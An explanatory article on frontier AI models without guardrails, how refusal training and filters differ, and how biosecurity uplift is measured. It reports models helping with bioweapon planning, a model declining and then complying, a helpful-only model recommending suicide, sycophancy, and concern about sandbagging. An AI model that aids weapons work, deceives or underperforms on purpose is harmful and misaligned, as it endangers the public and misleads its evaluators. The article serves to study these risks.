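# Can Unreleased AI Models Without Guardrails Be Made to Help with Dangerous Requests?

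## What is a frontier model like before its guardrails are added?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best known are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which respond to text with text and increasingly operate tools such as web browsers and code editors for the user. The public uses the last of several versions. Earlier versions, and separate ones that developers build for testing, lack some or all of the guardrails, which are the training and filters that keep the public version from helping with requests such as how to make a biological weapon.

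Adding guardrails to a model before releasing it is a fairly new practice. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that OpenAI then released larger and larger versions in stages, and released the full model that November, after the harms it feared had not appeared. The industry then settled on a different approach of testing a model, adding safety measures and releasing it, so the same model now exists in versions with and without guardrails.

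### From pretraining to the public product

It helps to follow a single request through the stages. Suppose someone types a plain request for help in producing a dangerous pathogen.

Development starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model has learned a good deal of virology but has not been trained to answer questions. Given the pathogen request, it continues the text, and might produce a list of similar questions, a textbook-style paragraph or an angry forum reply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes pretrained models as broadly capable but without built-in safety protocols, and liable to produce harmful output or fail to follow instructions.

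A low refusal rate in a base model is weak evidence of useful help, because an answer that does not refuse may not help either. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares a small open base model, Olmo-3-7B-Base, with two later post-trained versions of it, using 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A separate program labelled each answer, with separate labels for refusal and harm because the absence of one does not imply the other. Even the "harmful" label included answers that only repeated the request or began to comply.

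Some base models have also already been shaped by safety work. Developers can filter weapons-related material out of the pretraining text, though much of it is also ordinary science. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares safety measures introduced at different points in pretraining and finds that starting earlier left the model more likely to comply with harmless requests. OpenAI attributes part of the improved behaviour of its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to the make-up of the pretraining data. The base model is still the least guarded stage, but describing it as "before any guardrails" is a simplification.

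Post-training comes next. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and then rewards it for answers that people, or other AI models, prefer. This turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. A model with only this training would generally try to answer the pathogen request like any other. Such a version may never exist unless someone makes it on purpose, because developers usually mix refusal examples into the same training data.

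Developers deliberately make a version of the model that is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, which they call the helpful-only model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists one among the versions that exist during training. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model.) SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which describes the biosecurity organisation's 2026 tests of an OpenAI model, uses the term "railfree" for a model that has no filters around it and shows no learned refusal. Such a model would normally comply with the pathogen request, but Anthropic found that its own helpful-only version occasionally refused, or underperformed, on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. The company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

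A helpful-only model is better understood as a separate version of a model than as a stage every model goes through. The one Anthropic's testers used was a copy of Mythos 5.1 saved partway through training, without the harmlessness safeguards.

The main difference is whether a model has had refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches the model itself to decline requests. A refusal-trained model would typically turn down the pathogen request. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training the company's models to handle less clear-cut, dual-use questions, which serve both legitimate research and weapons work, by giving a high-level explanation and withholding the detail a novice would need. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capabilities in place.

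The last stage is the product, in which the developer surrounds the refusal-trained model with classifiers (separate programs that read requests or answers and block or flag the dangerous ones), monitoring and account checks. A classifier may block the pathogen request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through and the model answers, a filter can still block the answer, and the exchange may go to a human reviewer. OpenAI says it may also suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify law enforcement.

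### Guardrails in the weights and guardrails around them

Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so copies of those weights keep its effects. Classifiers, monitoring and account checks run separately on the developer's servers and act only on traffic that passes through those servers.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with the same weights but different safeguards. Fable, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also distinguishes a model's safety training from an input filter that screens requests before they reach the model. According to xAI, the filter blocks almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

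A user who gets a refusal usually cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter around it. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle biology tasks, found that refusals came most often from the providers' filters, before the model had begun to reason about the task. Much of a model's apparent caution may therefore come from these filters, and would disappear if someone switched them off.

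This is why "without guardrails" can mean three different things:

- The outer filters are off, but the model still has its refusal training.
- The filters are off and the refusal training is absent too, while the model still follows instructions. This is the helpful-only model.
- The model is a base model, with neither filters nor refusal training, and with no training in following instructions either.

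A model with only its filters off can refuse a request that a helpful-only model would answer. OpenAI disabled its biological content filters for SecureBio's tests. The launch candidate, the version closest to the planned release, still refused outright a task on evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The railfree variant of the same snapshot attempted the task and set the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that test. Its approach was already known, and SecureBio judged it inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out.

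Developers do not always use the phrase "no safeguards" carefully. Anthropic's September card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", but elsewhere describes Mythos as the same model as Fable with "more permissive safeguards" and reports that it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The card also describes a helpful-only model as having no safeguards, though Mythos is plainly not one. A claim that a model did something alarming "without safeguards" means little unless it is clear which layer was missing.

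People can also wrongly assume that every released model has strong guardrails. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, released models ranged from refusing under 10% of dangerous biology queries to refusing almost all of them. Among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the most cautious refused less than half. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested after its limited release with its safeguards in place, refused 66% of the high-risk prompts.

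### Why developers build a version that does not refuse

The main reason to build a model that will discuss pathogens with anyone who asks is to measure what it can do. To find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon, a developer has to ask the model weapons-related questions, and a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 55.78% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 63.11%. The difference is about 24 questions, and the refusals don't show how many of those Astra would have answered correctly. A model that refuses more often also gains more from this adjustment, so better safety training can look like greater capability. OpenAI attributes very large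 jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to safety training.

Testing a version that does not refuse lets evaluators observe what a model can do instead of guessing. Anthropic found that refusals were prone to cause underperformance in its expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model), its trials with human participants and its automated tests on known biological weapons. It therefore took several of the scores from the helpful-only snapshot.

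The helpful-only variant is an imperfect substitute for the released model. It was an earlier snapshot, and Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses its testers saw, such as overoptimistic plans and made-up figures, may be more pronounced in it. If so, the test understates what the released model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Treating refusals as a lack of knowledge would also understate the model's abilities, and that seems the larger error.

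Safety research is the other reason. To test whether a classifier catches dangerous answers, a team needs examples of them, which a model that always declines will not produce. Outside evaluators have similar needs, and Anthropic has them test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The Frontier Model Forum also mentions versions with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, for verified medical researchers working on vaccines. In 2025, OpenAI was developing rules for giving vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful models" for biology. These uses are all legitimate, but each increases the number of people who can access a less guarded model.

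### Willingness, capability and access

Whether a frontier model without guardrails is dangerous depends on whether it will help with dangerous requests, whether its help is any good, and whether people with bad intent can access it. Models meet some of these conditions but not others more often than one might expect.

Anthropic's tests on influence campaigns, in which a model tries to run a covert propaganda effort by itself, can reveal differences in capability that a refusal rate would miss. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well below the capability needed to run such a campaign autonomously, while the fully trained model refused. In September the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the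 test appears to have hit its ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous without malfunctioning, by obediently helping a malicious user. Tests of dangerous capability therefore measure what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish.

The usual measure of that is uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with other resources, usually the internet. Uplift depends on who is asking, since an explanation that greatly improves a beginner's chances may be worthless to a virologist. On the scale that Anthropic gives its expert testers, 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and 4 means rare insight at the level of a world-leading expert. Developers tie their stronger safeguards to capability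 thresholds that rest partly on such judgements.

The risk also depends on who has access. A helpful-only model with real knowledge of pathogens harms nobody as long as its only users are careful and honest. The people who can use an unreleased model mostly work at the company that built it. Running a model within that company is called internal deployment, and it often happens before release and sometimes without any release. It covers far more than dangerous-capability testing, since staff also use new models for everyday work such as writing code.

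OpenAI's rules now treat risk as beginning before a model's release, whereas public debate long treated release as the starting point. Its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, required safeguards for Astra even in internal use because the model could hack skillfully and act autonomously. According to OpenAI, these included encrypted copies of the model, tighter access controls, monitoring that alerts staff who can halt a task, and a period of restricted use before more employees could use Astra as a coding agent. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. It aimed these measures largely at a model acting outside its instructions, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that July. The problem is different when an employee or outside tester deliberately gives a harmful request to a helpful-only version, because the model would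 then be following its instructions.

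## Does a model without guardrails agree to help?

A model without guardrails usually agrees to help. A helpful-only model will attempt almost any request, including one for help with a weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes tests of a version of Claude Opus that the company had trained to refuse less. The model almost never refused openly, even when its standing instructions told it to. A base model is less predictable and may answer, decline or drift off the subject. Models with refusal training sometimes help too, so guarded and unguarded versions differ in how often they comply.

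### Why a model has to learn to refuse

Pretraining teaches a network to predict text, and that goal does not distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones. The text also contains many examples of people asking for things and getting them, so a base model has largely learned how to respond to requests before post-training begins. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) tested this by training base models on good responses alone, without the instructions that had prompted them. The resulting models could still respond to a wide range of instructions, so the paper concludes that they had learned to process instructions during pretraining. Later training mostly affects what kind of response they give.

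Developers have to teach a model to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) describes how the company trained GPT-4 to refuse certain instructions, such as direct requests for illegal advice. A grading scheme in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) sorts answers by whether they refuse, give reasons or contain anything harmful. Rewarding a model for refusing dangerous requests makes it more likely to refuse similar ones. Without those rewards, training still favours helpful answers, to the pathogen question as much as to any other, so a helpful-only model tends to comply.

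A base model has had neither kind of training, and it might continue a request in several ways, only one of which is to answer it. OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4 and left the base model out of its published comparison of versions, because expert testers had found it hard to draw out the behaviour they were looking for.

Some base models do refuse harmful requests, which suggests that refusal doesn't come only from post-training. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a study of small open models, found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the versions trained to chat. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests. In two of the models, chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had.

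One likely reason is that newer pretraining text includes ChatGPT's answers, some of which are refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 12B, whose training text predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests, though it "often just outputs nonsense", according to a comment by one of the authors under *Base LLMs refuse too*. When the prompt began by describing a polite and helpful assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, sometimes incompetently. Assistants in ordinary text sometimes turn down harmful instructions, so a base model predicting what an assistant would write will sometimes predict a refusal. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and a frontier base model might refuse much more or much less often.

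### GPT-4 before and after safety training

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next several months testing and adjusting it, with help from more than 50 outside experts. The system card it then published still shows unusually directly what safety training changes, because it prints answers from two versions of the model side by side. GPT-4-early had learned to follow instructions and had minimal safety measures, so it was close to a helpful-only model. GPT-4-launch was trained further to be more helpful and less harmful.

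One set of examples covers seven harmful requests, on subjects including violence, illegal gun sales and money laundering. The early version produced harmful content for all seven, in one case after a caveat that the ideas were not guaranteed to be ethical. The launch version declined six with a brief apology. The seventh asked for a hateful message that a social network would not take down, and the launch version wrote a toned-down one.

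The launch version could also be too cautious. When asked who the people getting married were, the early version made up some example sentences, while the launch version said it could not provide personal information about individuals. OpenAI included the two answers to illustrate bias in the early version's response, but they also show refusal training causing the model to refuse a harmless question.

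OpenAI describes the examples as cherry-picked, so they illustrate the contrast but don't show how often either version refused. They also give little evidence of whether the early version's help was any good. On weapons, the expert testers found that GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and that longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes.

### Helpful-only versions that still decline

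Anthropic now makes a version with reduced refusals whenever it tests a production model. It uses these versions to test capabilities, to train classifiers and, in automated tests, to play users who know about dangerous subjects. It does not generally use them for everyday coding or advice. The February 2026 report calls one of them "Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals", but the introduction to the same passage describes it as a version of Opus 4.5.

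A few refusals remained, so "reduced refusals" is a more accurate name than "helpful-only". These refusals were rare and hard to reproduce, and involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights. Anthropic does not list biological weapons among the exceptions, though its later helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused biology tasks.

The way Anthropic makes the reduced-refusal versions may explain some of the remaining refusals. It starts from a production model, which has already learned to refuse, and lightly retrains it to refuse less. Anthropic noted many cases in which the model's written reasoning contained only a statement that answering would be harmful or inappropriate, but the model answered anyway. The retraining had evidently changed how the model responded to harmful requests more than its ability to recognise them. It also had some effect on the model's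 standards. When Anthropic asked the model to grade other models' behaviour, it was much more permissive about cooperation with harmful requests.

Anthropic's main concern with these versions is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Sandbagging is harder to spot than an open refusal because the model's poor answers look much like those of a model that doesn't know any better. The developer could then conclude that the model is less dangerous than it is. Anthropic saw no clear evidence of sandbagging and considers it very unlikely, but acknowledges that it is difficult to test for directly in many subjects.

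Training a model to stop refusing can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals. Anthropic's version made things up slightly more often and scored modestly higher on measures of deception and self-preservation, though still within the low range of other recent Claude models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI used for internal evaluations, recommended suicide to users unprompted. The paper describes this as a likely side effect of the helpful-only training, and reports that further training on harmless data made it worse.

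Developers can also try to reduce refusals for particular customers. Anthropic lightly retrained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to refuse less in classified work, and offers this version, Claude Gov, to American national security agencies. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse. In some cases it cooperated with tasks beyond those the company had meant to affect, and Anthropic suggests that the lower refusal may have spread from one kind of task to others. If so, developers may have trouble making a model more willing in one area without making it more willing elsewhere.

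### Help from models that do have refusal training

The February report also covers Anthropic's production models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which had both been through refusal training. Anthropic had developed new tests of computer use, in which a model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Both models were more open to misuse in this setting. In some instances they knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons and to other serious crimes.

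This was a weakness in a particular setting more than a general failure to refuse. In the same assessment, Opus 4.6 had an overall rate of misbehaviour, including going along with users' harmful requests, similar to that of the best-behaved recent frontier models. One possible explanation is that refusal training relies heavily on conversations, where the harmful request is stated plainly. When a model works through a task on a computer, the harm may be spread over many small steps that each look like routine office work.

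*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports an asymmetry between refusals in conversation and refusals when a model acts through tools. The study counts a reply as a non-refusal if the only reason the model gives for not acting is that it is unable to, rather than that the action is harmful. Such a reply may go on to indicate how someone else could carry out the action. Counting these replies as refusals would make models look more cautious than they are.

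Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* led with the computer-use finding and said Anthropic considered the risk low but not negligible. In its report, Anthropic applied the rating "very low but not negligible" to much broader categories, including sabotage by AI models acting on their own and the use of Claude to produce known chemical or biological weapons. It did not rate the computer-use result separately.

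### David Relman's test of an unreleased chatbot

The best-known account of an unreleased model helping with a biological attack comes from David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats. In the summer of 2025 an AI company hired him to test a chatbot before its release. He described the test in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). He didn't name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement, and he didn't name the pathogen for fear of inspiring an attack.

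Relman said that the chatbot explained how to modify a notorious pathogen to resist known treatments. It then described how an attacker might release the pathogen, identifying a security gap at a public target and outlining a plan to maximize casualties with little chance of getting caught. He was most disturbed by how much it offered unprompted. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the newspaper. He was shaken enough to go for a walk to clear his head.

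An assistant that offers more than the user asked for is often doing what its training rewarded. Developers want a model to mention the visa a traveller forgot when it helps plan a holiday, and without refusal training it could volunteer help with planning an attack in the same way. That may be what Relman saw, but it is hard to be sure because the public accounts do not show which guardrails the chatbot had.

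If the model was a helpful-only version, its compliance would be expected, and the alarming part is the extent of its knowledge. If it was a nearly finished product with its filters on, both the refusal training and the filters failed. It could also have been an intermediate version, such as a refusal-trained model with its filters off. A weakly guarded product would not have been unusual, since some released models in SecureBio's tests seldom refused dangerous biology questions.

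The company added some guardrails after Relman's testing, and he considered them insufficient. This doesn't settle the matter, because the company might have been fixing a product that had failed a test or taking the next planned step after testing an unguarded version. Outsiders have little means of checking. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, points out that developers measure safety privately and against their own standards. They also have no obligation to publish the results.

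### How the companies responded

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded in the same article, but to other conversations. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for both companies, had shared transcripts of his chats with publicly available models. In one of them, Claude gave him a recipe for a new toxin for use on rodents, which he said a biologist could adapt to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed. She distinguished text that sounds plausible from the help someone would need to act on it, and said the company accepts some unnecessary refusals in biology out of caution.

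In one chat, ChatGPT declined to model how biological material would spread through the air, then did so anyway, using pollen. An OpenAI spokesperson said the example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". In The New York Times article, that remark refers only to the ChatGPT conversation. Futurism's retelling applied it to expert stress testing in general, which makes it sound as though OpenAI was dismissing Relman's test.

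Both companies' replies addressed how useful the answers were, and neither denied that its model had answered. Anthropic made a similar distinction in September 2026, after it disrupted five attempts to use Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company did not regard these cases as evidence that Claude was making a biological attack imminent.

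The companies are right that a fluent answer can be useless, and someone without laboratory training may be unable to tell. But when the newspaper shared its transcripts with seven experts in virology and biosecurity, not all of them dismissed the answers. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan of attack, since experienced people often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it.

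## How good is the help when it is tested on paper?

The New York Times collected chat transcripts, but experts and companies disagreed about how much a model's answers would help an attacker, and a handful of chats can't settle that. Developers try to measure it on paper by giving a written problem to an unguarded model, or to a person using one, and having graders mark the answer, without anyone handling a pathogen.

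On these tests the help is good and has improved quickly. Frontier models outscore specialists on difficult questions about laboratory work, and in recent trials, people who planned with a model generally did better than people with only the internet. But plans made with a model still tend to contain mistakes that would make them fail.

### Question sets

The simplest test is a list of questions with known answers. The most famous one in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed and what to change. Virologists learn much of this in the lab, so people who have only read textbooks tend to do badly.

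Experts also do badly on the test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) reports that three dozen leading experts took portions of it and averaged 22%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about level with teams of top virologists. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the experts answered questions within their own specialities, so unfamiliar questions don't explain their low score. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below the experts to comfortably above them.

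Scores have changed little since. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 57.4%, slightly above earlier Claude models, according to *Section 2*, part of an outside summary of the model's system card. GPT-6 Astra scored in the same range that September on the same number of virology troubleshooting questions, though refusals may have lowered its score. The questions that models still get wrong may also be unusually hard or have debatable answers. Whatever the reason, the test is no longer very useful for comparing frontier models.

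A question set is easy to repeat, which makes it useful for tracking trends. It measures how well a model answers when somebody else has already described the problem clearly. It doesn't test whether a person with a failed experiment can notice what matters, describe it, and then decide whether to believe the answer.

The research division of Scale AI, an American AI company, tested that situation more directly in a study published in February 2026, which gave the questions to biology novices who could use language models. The novices averaged 28%, higher than the experts but about half of what the latest models score alone. They presumably used older models than the ones in the May comparison, which would explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the novices themselves. Someone with no training has little basis for choosing between two plausible explanations that a model offers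 for a failed experiment, and may overrule a correct answer because it sounds odd.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has collected oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, considers it a basic problem with AI help that people who need a model's advice won't know when that advice is bad. This also makes it hard to say who gains most from a model. Joe Torres, who co-wrote a laboratory study of novices, told Hindustan Times that the field lacks good data on whether models have the biggest effect on people with laboratory experience or on "AI power users", people skilled at getting the most out of models.

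Measuring uplift requires comparing the 28% figure with the result for novices who had no model, not with the experts' 22%.

### Long written tasks

In other tests, the model writes out a whole procedure, and graders mark it against a list of what a correct answer should contain. A written procedure is closer to what a person planning an experiment would want, and the model can't pass by recognising the right option among several.

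Frontier models do very well on these too. Claude models scored between 0.79 and a perfect 1.00 on Anthropic's long virology tasks (*Section 2*). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. The same month, two scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, showed that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of one such process.

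A high score means a written procedure satisfied the people or programs marking it. The marking scheme can cover only what its writers thought to include, and some laboratory knowledge is hard to put into words. Anthropic gives the example of the subtle visual cues scientists use to judge when a reaction is ready. A protocol could leave these out and still get full marks.

Some tasks avoid this problem because software can check the result. In one, the model analyses genetic sequences and predicts what they do. On average, Mythos Preview did better than the 75th percentile of leading American specialists in machine learning and biology, but it didn't consistently match the 90th.

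Such comparisons are hard to make fair. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to how Anthropic ran a related task in designing RNA sequences. The human participants had two to three hours. The model had up to two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The reviewers price those tokens at $50 and a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

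Their estimate is rough, since their figures for pay and tokens alone would give a ratio of 6 to 15, before counting the cost of the processor. The objection still matters because models often do better on hard problems when they can work longer. A test that stops a model early therefore understates what a patient user with a larger budget could get. The reviewers suggest that Anthropic show how the score changes as the allowance grows.

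### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, a specialist works with the model at length, asks follow-up questions and judges how much it helped. This catches problems that a marking scheme can miss, especially in how a model responds to a bad idea.

Anthropic's testers found that its models were sycophantic, regularly made things up and were overconfident about implausible ideas, according to Hindustan Times. When an expert proposed something unworkable, the model often encouraged the idea and elaborated on it instead of suggesting an alternative. In one exercise, biologists used Mythos to draw up detailed plans for a catastrophic biological agent. Evaluators found flaws in even the best plans, and one said Mythos had suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure".

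Sycophancy probably handicaps a novice more than an expert. An expert who knows that a step is wrong can push back and get a better answer, while a novice is likely to accept the encouragement. Expert sessions may therefore overstate what an untrained person would get from the same model. They are better evidence about skilled attackers, who may also gain more. Cassidy Nelson, director of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-term Resilience in London, thinks people with advanced degrees in biology might be more likely to benefit than people with no scientific background.

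The small number of experts is a serious limitation. Two took part in the chemical red-teaming of Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5.1, the LessWrong reviewers count three on chemical weapons, and think the tests with human experts may have involved fewer than ten people altogether. One unusually generous or severe judge could change the result. Basic red-teaming also has no comparison group, so an expert can say that a model was useful, but has to guess how much of the same help they could have found in an afternoon of searching.

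### Planning trials

Anthropic ran several controlled trials, including one for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, says each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through the recruiting companies Sepal AI and Mercor. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

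Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the model had been better than its predecessors at advising novices on producing biological weapons.

If each group has nine people, the gap between the two average scores has to be about as big as the ordinary spread of scores from one person to another before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A trial this small could easily miss a moderate but real improvement. The trial did find a big difference, which is more informative than finding none would have been, but its estimate of the size of that difference is imprecise.

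Anthropic later ran trials on harder virology work with more knowledgeable participants. For Mythos Preview, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in the best condition, according to *Section 2*. That is an uplift ratio of about 2.5. The summary labels the best condition "agentic Mythos Preview", so the model may have done much of the work itself. If so, the ratio compares unaided people with a largely independent model, and is a weaker measure of how much the model helps people.

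The maximum score is 1 and the control group scored 0.27, so the ratio could not have exceeded 3.7, however good the model was. A better-informed control group would lower that limit. The ratio also doesn't mean that an attack would be 2.5 times as likely to succeed, because a plan can get most of its marks and still contain a mistake that would make it fail.

Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per plan, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6. Hindustan Times describes Anthropic's participants as experts with PhDs, who worked much faster and wrote better protocols with Claude than people with only the internet did. But every protocol contained critical errors that would have made it fail in a real experiment. The drop in errors still matters, because a skilled person has fewer to find and fix, and the next model may leave even fewer.

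### Why trials disagree

In an earlier trial, RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without language models from the summer of 2023. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that a difference at least as large would turn up about 64% of the time if the models had no effect). Anthropic attributes the change since then to better models, and that is probably the main reason, but a trial with 15 teams could also have missed a modest effect.

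A more recent study found much less uplift in biology than Anthropic's results might suggest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that a team at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran before a model's release. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) For the biological part, the team recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. The participants planned attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

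The researchers tested whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch by comparing those who had it from the start with those who had only ordinary internet search. They tested whether it helped improve an existing plan by having one group plan without it on the first day and revise with it on the second. No group revised a plan without the model, so some of the second day's improvement could have come from the extra day of work.

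Experts sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as those of a PhD-level teacher, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. Good instructions evidently didn't always produce a better plan than people could write without the model, so tests that look only at a model's answers may overstate how much it helps.

Amazon's result doesn't show that Anthropic's results are wrong, because the two companies tested different models on different people and scored them differently. Amazon's team also required a difference to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Its study combined several chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, so it was broader than Anthropic's planning trial. Gupta and colleagues see this lack of comparability as the field's main weakness, since developers disagree even about who counts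 as a non-expert.

All of these trials also test only planning. Anthropic calls text-based trials "imperfect proxies for real-world scenarios", because an attacker would also need materials, practical skill and persistence. A laboratory trial of novices, published in February 2026, found no significant uplift.

### What the developers concluded

By 2025 the leading developers had stopped saying their models were safe in this respect. OpenAI first applied its High level in biology in July 2025, as a precaution, and has treated its most capable models as High since then. At the time, OpenAI defined High as covering models that could meaningfully help people with basic training create known biological threats. Hindustan Times reports that Google also added precautionary safeguards in 2025.

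Anthropic had taken a similar step that May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections that it calls ASL-3. After testing the model, Anthropic could no longer rule out that it would give significant help to people with basic technical training, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. The company described the step as "precautionary and provisional".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now sets out two thresholds, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-1 concerns known weapons, while CB-2 concerns novel ones and teams with much more money and skill.

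The evidence for CB-1 has grown stronger since 2025. *CB Threat Models*, from the same outside summary as *Section 2*, describes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold. The model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time, and it could combine knowledge from different fields well. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5, a later and less powerful model released in June 2026, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. Anthropic was less sure how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise.

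Anthropic has become less confident in its judgments about whether its models can help produce novel weapons. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was "not yet at the level of capability" to help well-resourced actors produce them. By June, it had concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said it thought "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

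Both conclusions can be true, because a skilled team can gain a lot from a model and still need a rare specialist to finish the job. But it is hard to judge from outside how close the model comes to replacing that specialist. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a personal wiki's summary of the system card, reports that in one tabletop exercise teams of generalist biologists using Mythos 5 did better than teams of specialists. If that is right, the model was already making up for some missing expertise, at least on paper.

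In July, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5, which it judged no riskier than Mythos 5 in this area. It also found that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. According to a news item on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's August Risk Report rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones. The rating for known weapons was one level higher than in February.

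### How Anthropic reworded CB-2

Mythos 5 did not cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but the company had revised that threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the model's system card and two days before it published the one for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic was presumably already testing Mythos 5 when it made the revision.

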